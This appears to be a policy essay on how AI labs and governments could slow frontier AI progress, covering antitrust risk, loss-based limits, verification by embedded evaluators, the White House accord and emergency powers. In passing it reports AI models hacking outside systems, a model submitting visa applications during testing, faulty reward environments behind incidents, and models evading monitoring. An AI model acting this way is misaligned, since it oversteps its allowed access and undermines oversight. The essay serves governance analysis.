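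On 12 September, Amodei published a three-part plan. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The parts need not happen strictly in order. By pacing, he meant that training would continue but companies would have enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei wrote that he had seen little point in the 2023 pause because models were then too weak to deceive or to act coherently on their own, and he compared studying their alignment at that stage to studying human psychology in bacteria.

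By 30 November, OpenAI's leaders were also arguing for shared standards. Altman and Brockman accept that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing interest in having the most capable systems. They argue that people have a separate interest in controlling the future, which is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their essay is a starting point for negotiation and does not commit OpenAI or anyone else to a specific number.

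As Altman pointed out in November, the companies that signed the accord at the White House agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. But six months after Anthropic's call for a verifiable slowdown, no coordination on compute had been announced.

### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. For example, if all the bakers in a town agree to bake half as much bread, they can charge more for each loaf, and a court will condemn the agreement without considering their reasons for it.

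A joint pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead warns that a court might treat it as an output limit. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering engineering quality, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who don't buy the products.

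The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Form of joint pause | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | The companies have no agreement |
| Each company has a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | High | They promise each other to limit output |
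| A statute requires the pause | Low | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Notifications, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also evidence that an agreement exists. Felstead therefore thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against signing an agreement. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damages, and a long case would be expensive even for a company that won.

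Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals in Amodei's September essay on the day he published it. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that within a week, on 18 September, four subscribers sued the four companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argued that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Public support for an idea is weak evidence of a binding deal, but the suit shows that even talking about pace exposes a company to litigation.

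Companies can reduce this uncertainty by asking the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division to review a specific plan in advance. The Division replies with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely, but the Division can change its mind later. Customers and state attorneys general can still sue, so a letter would not have stopped the September lawsuit.

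An antitrust review ordinarily takes several months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, on 24 March 2020, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offered to answer public health requests within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. On 4 April, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division cleared a plan by medical distributors to work with the government on supplying protective equipment. Officials can therefore move within days, but the distributors wanted to get more goods to hospitals. A plan for companies to produce less would be much harder to approve in a week.

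The authorities also seemed unwilling to help in September 2026. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. The administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Its suspicion is understandable, since rules that keep every company in its current position could benefit those already ahead.

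Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. I think Altman is right about shared tests and safety research. US law directs courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and limits the damages if the partners notify the government. But Amodei's caution seems justified for a joint limit on compute or pace.

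The laboratories could avoid much of the legal risk if each adopted the same limit on its own. If OpenAI read about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and independently copied it, the two companies would have no agreement that a court could find illegal. But either could drop the limit at any time, so this approach suits a short wait better than a long pause.

### What unit to limit

Laboratories can count training operations fairly easily, but a fixed number of operations produces a better model every year. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the result instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which they call pretraining loss:

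loss = −average of ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model always gives that token a probability of 25%, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

OpenAI published its own scores with the proposal. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to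 chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it also reflects gains from better algorithms and data. Cotra calls it a natural metric for limits. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. If that is still true, laboratories cannot set a limit by predicting the score at which models become dangerous. They would have to pick a point somewhat beyond their current models and stop there to examine what the new models can do.

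Comparing scores between companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two laboratories test their models on the same 1,000 words. One divides them into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, for a total of 2,600. The other divides them into 1,700 tokens with an average loss of 1.6, for a total of 2,720. The second model has the better score per token but is slightly worse at predicting the text. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct this, provided that both laboratories used the same text and neither had trained on it.

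Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve and a list of objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

The most serious problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that the measure leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the measure would have missed most of the company's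 progress in that time.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily alter training in response, making the loss look worse without weakening the model. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries greater alignment risks. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also worries that laboratories could use a halt in pretraining to find better ways to train, then move faster once the limit rose.

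Kaplan would therefore also track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An AI research automation trigger measures the last of these, but it is also the hardest to use as a limit. Even after 11 weeks of work at one company, METR could give only a wide range for it. A shared waiting period avoids much of this trouble because laboratories measure it in days, though they would still need a test for which models count as new.

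### How one company could check another

A company will not let a competitor read its training records, and competition lawyers would object if it did. A third party has to read them and report whether the company kept to the agreement. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any agreement on pace. METR's team inside Anthropic, for example, could compare the company's records with an agreed limit and tell OpenAI only whether Anthropic was within it. OpenAI would need evaluators with similar access so that Anthropic could verify its compliance too.

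What the evaluators need depends on the promise:

| Promise | Evidence | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | List of chips, job records, electricity use and cloud bills | Yes, if the company cooperates |
| Limit on automated capability research | The same records, with a purpose for every job | Partly; companies have no common definitions |
| Waiting period | Fingerprints of each model's weights and records of who used them | Yes, but companies would have to adopt the procedure |
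| Joint pause | Job records showing no large runs | Yes, if the company cooperates |

Evaluators can check many chips by sampling. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare the saved fingerprints with the training history that the company had declared. If a secret run used a fraction f of the company's chips and inspectors examined n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one from that run would be

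1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a run uses 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one from the run. The method fails if the company can alter the saved fingerprints, so it needs secure chips or firmware that laboratories do not yet use for this purpose. Replacing existing chips would take years, although software updates might provide some of the functions.

Sampling also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. A company could rent a cluster through a subsidiary or pay a partner to train a model. Evaluators could look for this in bank records and contracts, and cloud providers could report large customers. A frontier training run is so expensive that it is hard to hide completely, but the small experiments that make up much of automated research are much easier to hide. A limit on large runs is therefore easier to verify than a limit on research by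 AI agents, even though the second would do more to address the automation that set off the trigger.

### How long an agreement would take

The following estimates assume that the companies want an agreement. The favourable case also assumes that they choose a simple limit, such as a waiting period, and that the Justice Department offers fast reviews.

| Obstacle | Favourable case | Ordinary case |
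|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on terms and measures | 1 month | 3 to 4 months |
| Competition review | 2 to 4 weeks | 3 to 6 months |
| Setting up verification | 1 month | 4 to 6 months |
| Total, with some work in parallel | 2 to 3 months | 7 to 10 months |

The fast review takes more than seven days because companies first have to gather the information. In the ordinary case, evaluators could prepare during the legal review, so the total is shorter than the sum of the three delays. The verification estimate is based on a new organisation's first audit, which would probably take 16 to 27 weeks.

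If the laboratories had started on 10 November 2026, the limits would begin between January and February 2027 in the favourable case, and between June and September 2027 in the ordinary case. If progress ran at twice the baseline pace, the delay would allow 4 to 6 months of baseline progress in the favourable case and 14 to 20 months in the ordinary case. If the Justice Department refused outright, the remaining options would be parallel promises or legislation.

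Laboratories could do most of this work before a trigger. They could agree now on a test text, a format for job records and the wording of a pause, then ask for a review of the complete plan. After a trigger, they would only have to carry out the plan, which could take days.

### Agreement with China

An agreement with Chinese developers would take longer, because companies on either side could promise little without their governments. A US–China hotline for AI incidents, announced in September 2026, addresses a narrower problem. If a swarm of agents from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and share what they knew about stopping it. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the hotline does not limit compute or reveal how fast a laboratory is moving.

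The Cold War suggests that governments can set up a communication channel much faster than they can agree on arms limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, six years after talks began. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic pointed to agreements on such missiles as a loose model for an AI pause. But inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. Large data centres are visible too, but a better training algorithm can fit in a short file, which is harder for inspectors to find.

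A treaty with inspections would probably take years, and even one year would be fast. A simpler promise, such as not starting training runs above a certain size for six months, might take less time if the American and Chinese governments were both frightened. Each would still want some way to check the other's data centres, but it is hard to imagine American evaluators embedded in a Chinese laboratory in the near future.

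Amodei thinks global coordination is worth attempting but difficult to verify. Lifland gives it much more weight. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan's weakness is that the American lead would shrink during negotiations. If a treaty took as long to negotiate as the missile talks did, a lead of 6 to 12 months could run out long before it was agreed.

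### Whether a partial agreement gives away the lead

The main argument against a partial agreement, found in Anthropic's own essay, is that if only some developers slow down, the least cautious ones may catch up, leaving everyone less safe. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that a slowdown was "literally impossible", giving Musk as an example of someone who would never agree. Musk's public support for Amodei's plan in September weakens that example, though supporting the plan is much easier than following it.

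Axios compares the laboratories' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Anthropic's promise to slow down if others verifiably do so describes a different situation, in which a company prefers to cooperate once it is confident that its rivals will. Suppose a laboratory values a joint slowdown at 10, racing alone at 8, racing against others at 4 and slowing alone at 0. If p is the probability that its rivals comply, slowing down is the better choice when

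10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two thirds. Verification could raise p enough to make an agreement hold. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, no level of trust would be enough, and the agreement would need penalties. Nobody outside the companies knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

An agreement can also leave some developers out without giving them the lead, as long as the members do not use up all of their advantage. Suppose the members are L months ahead, measured at the outsiders' pace, and slow to a fraction v of that pace. The outsiders then catch up after

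L / (1 − v) months

If the members have a six-month lead and stop completely, the outsiders catch up in six months. If the members continue at half the outsiders' pace, catching up takes 12 months, and at three quarters of the pace it takes 24. A moderate slowdown can therefore last much longer than a pause, though the members' models keep improving during it. The outsiders might also slow a little, because they would have fewer new models and published methods to copy.

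Members could write this into the agreement, with a clause that lets them speed up again if an outsider comes within, say, two months of them. They would need to know how far outsiders had progressed. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published loss curves that include unreleased models, which makes their progress easier to estimate, but a developer that refused to join would have little reason to publish similar curves.

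## Government action: the White House accord, emergency powers and legislation

A government can bind every developer in its territory, including those that would stay out of an agreement among laboratories. Laboratories that make such an agreement also risk an antitrust suit. A government could ask developers for voluntary promises, which the White House obtained within weeks in September 2026. It could use its existing powers, which takes days if they fit the case. It could also pass a law, but that usually takes more than a year to change what anyone does.

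### The White House accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

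The text is short, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
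2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The original text had no deadlines, named no agency to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it "morally binding".

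The accord also does little about the pace of research. A company could follow all four commitments while doubling the speed of its research, and would not have to tell the government that it had met an AI research automation trigger. The controls might catch an agent that broke into another company's computers, but would not limit how much an obedient agent contributed to the next model.

### What has followed the accord

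*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, who had said he was suspicious of antitrust exemptions for AI companies.

The task force moved quickly when it had an incident to respond to. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. This prompted the task force's first "action", at most nine days after Trump announced the group. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 16 October the task force had adopted a charter and told laboratories to report such incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility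 will not be tolerated".

The task force and the companies did not agree on dates for the accord's main commitments until 3 December.

| Date | Step | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and the companies sign the accord | 0 |
| 4 October | Trump announces the task force | 5 |
| 3 December | The task force and companies agree on dates | 65 |
| 31 December | Companies form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls | 93 |
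| 31 January 2027 | Companies have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance | 124 |
| 22 April to 8 July 2027 | First audits finish, if they take 16 to 27 weeks from the end of December | 205 to 282 |

The last row is an estimate based on how long a new organisation would probably need for a first audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that no date has been agreed. The companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors could take as long as they like. On this estimate, the agreement, which was signed in less than three weeks, would take seven to nine months to produce its first outside findings.

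Another problem is that the board committees are supposed to review compliance by 31 January, probably almost three months before the earliest of these audits would finish, so they would have to rely mainly on what the company's own staff told them. The commitment is also soft, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* has the companies "aim to" hold these meetings.

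The December deadline changes little for Anthropic, because METR's evaluators have worked inside the company since October. It could matter much more at a company that has never let outsiders examine its unreleased models.

### The argument over self-policing

The administration's case for voluntary commitments starts from the belief that light regulation helped the United States take the lead in AI. In June, Trump justified his executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) partly on the grounds that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order lets federal officials examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before public release. Developers can decline (Newsday, 2026). The examination is also tied to release, so a model that a company used only for its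 own research could go unexamined.

The vice president made a similar case when the administration presented the accord, praising its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump's adviser David Sacks thought the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

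There are good practical arguments for voluntary standards. Companies and officials can change one at their next meeting, whereas an agency might need a year to amend a rule. A statutory limit on training compute set in 2023, for example, would have missed many of the later gains from reinforcement learning. Companies may also share more information with officials who cannot fine them. And a bad voluntary standard does less damage than a bad law, because companies can abandon it.

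Critics object that a company can abandon a good standard just as easily, and it has most reason to do so when a competitor is catching up. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu also notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team, the accord's second layer, would not have helped if executives had ignored it too. The independent board committee is meant to prevent this, but it is also part of the company.

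The third layer depends on who does the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's own firm sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but her objection is sound. A company could meet the December deadline by giving a dozen specialists access to its unreleased models, or just by paying a consultant to read its policies.

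The accord may be slightly more enforceable than it looks. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deceptive. It could try the same argument about safety promises. If a company copied the four commitments into its published safety framework, California could also fine it for not following them. But neither route would stop a training run, and a case could take years.

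### What emergency powers can reach

A president who wanted more than promises would probably look first at the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the president direct private industry for national defence, which the law defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically, so they may have lapsed when a president wants to use them.

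| Power | What a president could do | Limit for halting AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priorities | Make a company fill a government order before its other orders | Compels work, so it stops other work only by displacing it |
| Defense Production Act, allocation | Direct materials, services and facilities to national defence | Controlling the general civilian market for a material requires a finding that it is scarce and essential to defence |
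| Defense Production Act, information | Demand business records, with subpoenas if necessary | Obtains information only |
| Defense Production Act, voluntary agreements | Give companies an antitrust defence for an approved joint plan | Companies must agree to take part |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad |
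| Communications Act, wartime powers | Close or take over facilities for wire communication in a war or threat of war | Training can continue without an outside connection |

The allocation power comes closest to a halt. If the government ordered a developer to devote 60% of its chips to finding flaws in power station software, the developer would have much less compute for its next model, even without a ban on training one. A court would probably ask whether the government needed that much compute for defence. If officials had said publicly that they wanted to slow AI research, the developer's lawyers would cite those statements as evidence that the order had another purpose.

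The provision on voluntary agreements could also reduce the legal risk of coordination among laboratories. A company that follows an approved plan can use it as a defence in antitrust cases, including those brought by customers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting in May 2020 on such an agreement for medical supplies, which took effect in August. Those three months are about as long as an ordinary competition review, but the agreement gives much stronger protection than a letter from the Justice Department. A joint plan to secure models against theft would fit the law well, but a plan to train fewer models would be an odd use of an act meant to increase production, and the attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive plan could achieve the same purpose.

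Only the information power has had a real test in AI. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the largest models. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure that California later used. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of safety tests. At the end of January 2024, the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel these reports, so the department met its deadline.

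The department moved more slowly to make the arrangement permanent. It proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it. This history shows that a president can start collecting information from AI developers in about three months, which would bring six months of baseline progress at double pace, and that a successor can end the programme in a day.

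Critics objected even to this limited use, arguing that Congress had written the act to secure supplies in an emergency and that Biden was using it to regulate an ordinary commercial technology. Their argument would be much stronger against a halt, because courts now expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive decides questions of vast economic significance. Stopping the leading AI companies from training models would surely be such a question.

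Courts can overturn a presidential order quickly. On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and on 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. A modern order to stop training might last about as long, or only a few days if a judge suspended it at once. A pause that short might still help if the danger was a particular swarm of agents that staff could secure within a week, but it would do little for alignment research that needed another year.

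The penalties are also weak. Wilfully breaking an order under the priorities and allocation powers can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so the government would have to rely on the threat of prison or on a court injunction.

### What made the Boeing 737 MAX order quick

Governments can halt an industrial activity within days when the law already gives an agency the authority to do so. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hesitated, then issued an emergency order on 13 March that took effect immediately, completing the halt three days after the crash.

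The FAA needed no new law or negotiations with Boeing. Anyone with a radar screen can also tell whether an aircraft is flying.

| Condition | 737 MAX in 2019 | Frontier AI training in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing authority | Federal law allows emergency orders against unsafe aircraft | No federal law clearly allows an order to halt a training run |
| Named regulator | The FAA, which had certified the aircraft | A task force and a testing centre that work with companies by agreement |
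| Clear object | Two aircraft models, with every US plane on a public register | Jobs on private chips, which a company can split up or relabel |

The FAA's grounding order came 135 days after another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia, on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. After that crash, the FAA told pilots how to handle the suspected fault but let the aircraft keep flying. An internal analysis soon afterwards estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency therefore had the power and a reason to act more than three months before the second crash. An AI regulator could make the same mistake, particularly if the evidence was a disputed estimate of how fast research was moving.

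The grounding also put the burden of proof on Boeing. US airlines could not fly the aircraft again until the FAA was satisfied with the repairs, in November 2020, 20 months after the order. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself that it had met the conditions for resuming training, and resumed after 11 days.

The European Commission has a power somewhat closer to the FAA's. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, and can fine a developer that refuses. But the power covers only what companies offer in Europe, so a developer in California could withdraw a model from European customers and keep using it to build the next one.

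### The blocked bill and Amodei's five principles

Only new legislation could give a US agency clear authority over training. On 29 September, the day of the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Two months later, Amodei set out five elements that he thinks an effective federal law should have. They differ greatly in how much a government would have to build before they worked:

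| Principle | What it would need | Likely time from passage to operation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | A duty to assess risks and report the results, which some developers already do | 1 to 3 months |
| Testing and auditing | Standards for tests, and rules on who counts as an independent auditor | 6 to 18 months |
| Embedded evaluators | Enough qualified people, security checks and rights of access | 2 to 9 months |
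| A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement | A waiting period, a definition of the models it covers and an agency able to extend it | 1 to 6 months |
| Pacing the frontier | An agreed measure of progress and somebody with authority to set the pace | 12 months or more |

The times are rough estimates. The low figure for embedded evaluators comes from Anthropic, where METR's team started 33 days after the company committed to the idea, but a law would also have to cover companies that did not want evaluators. The speed limit, for which Amodei proposes an initial 60 to 90 days, could start almost as soon as a president signed the bill if Congress wrote the number of days into the text. Deciding which models are "significantly more capable" would take longer.

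Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum. States could go further in most areas, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be sued for harm caused by its negligence. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and argues that any restriction on state laws should cover only the subjects the federal law addresses. How far the federal law limits state laws may be the hardest part to negotiate. Companies that object to following several states' rules might accept a federal law only if it replaced those rules, but supporters of the state laws would then be giving up rules already in force for federal ones that might take years to work.

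Political conditions for legislation could improve in 2027. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI development are growing. But Trump will still be president, and he has resisted calls for new safety rules. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. A bill that turns the accord's four commitments into law probably has the best chance, because Trump has already signed a document acknowledging that it "may make sense to codify these steps". Such a bill would set deadlines and penalties for the audits but leave out the speed limit and the pacing rules, the two principles aimed most directly at automated research.

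### How long a law would take

Congress can move quickly after a disaster. Sixty-nine days after the September 11 attacks, on 19 November 2001, President Bush signed a law creating a federal airport security agency. The agency took another year to put its own screeners in airports. Without such pressure, even a simple reporting law can take years to implement. In March 2022, Congress ordered companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but left the details to an agency. Four and a half years later, companies were still preparing for the rules.

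Most of that difference comes from how much Congress leaves to be settled after a law passes. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and developers had to comply from January 2026, because the main duties were in the statute itself. A federal law written the same way could also take effect within three months.

These examples suggest the following lead times, counted from the day officials start work on a response. The last column again assumes that research moves at twice the baseline pace.

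| Government action | To adopt it | To put it into operation | Total | Baseline progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order under a clear existing power | Days | Days to weeks | Up to 1 month | Up to 2 months |
| Demand for information under the Defense Production Act | 1 to 4 weeks | 2 to 3 months | 2 to 4 months | 4 to 8 months |
| Approved voluntary agreement under the same act | 3 to 4 months | 1 to 2 months | 4 to 6 months | 8 to 12 months |
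| Law passed in a crisis, with duties in the text | 2 to 4 months | 1 to 3 months | 3 to 7 months | 6 to 14 months |
| Ordinary law that needs agency rules | 12 to 24 months | 6 to 24 months | 18 to 48 months | 3 to 8 years |

The table has no row for an order to halt training under existing emergency powers. A president could sign such an order in a day, but a court might suspend it before it achieved anything.

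If the new Congress started work in January 2027, a crisis law could take effect between April and August of that year, and an ordinary one between the middle of 2028 and the start of 2031. Congress could also attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which it has passed without a break for more than six decades. The bill usually becomes law in December, so the provisions could pass at the end of 2027, between the crisis and ordinary timelines.

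Congress could avoid repeating this delay by giving an agency emergency powers in advance. For example, a law could let the agency suspend specified kinds of training and internal use for 30 days if embedded evaluators reported that a developer had met its trigger and that its safeguards were inadequate. The agency would need a judge's approval to extend the suspension. The law would take as long to pass as any other, but orders under it could take effect within days, as the FAA's did.

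A president could abuse such a power, for example by using it against a company whose leaders had criticised the administration. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" among Trump's supporters. Requiring a finding from evaluators whom the president cannot dismiss would reduce that risk, as would applying the same test to every developer above a certain size. However, a neutral test would be harder to write for the pace of research than for a type of aircraft.
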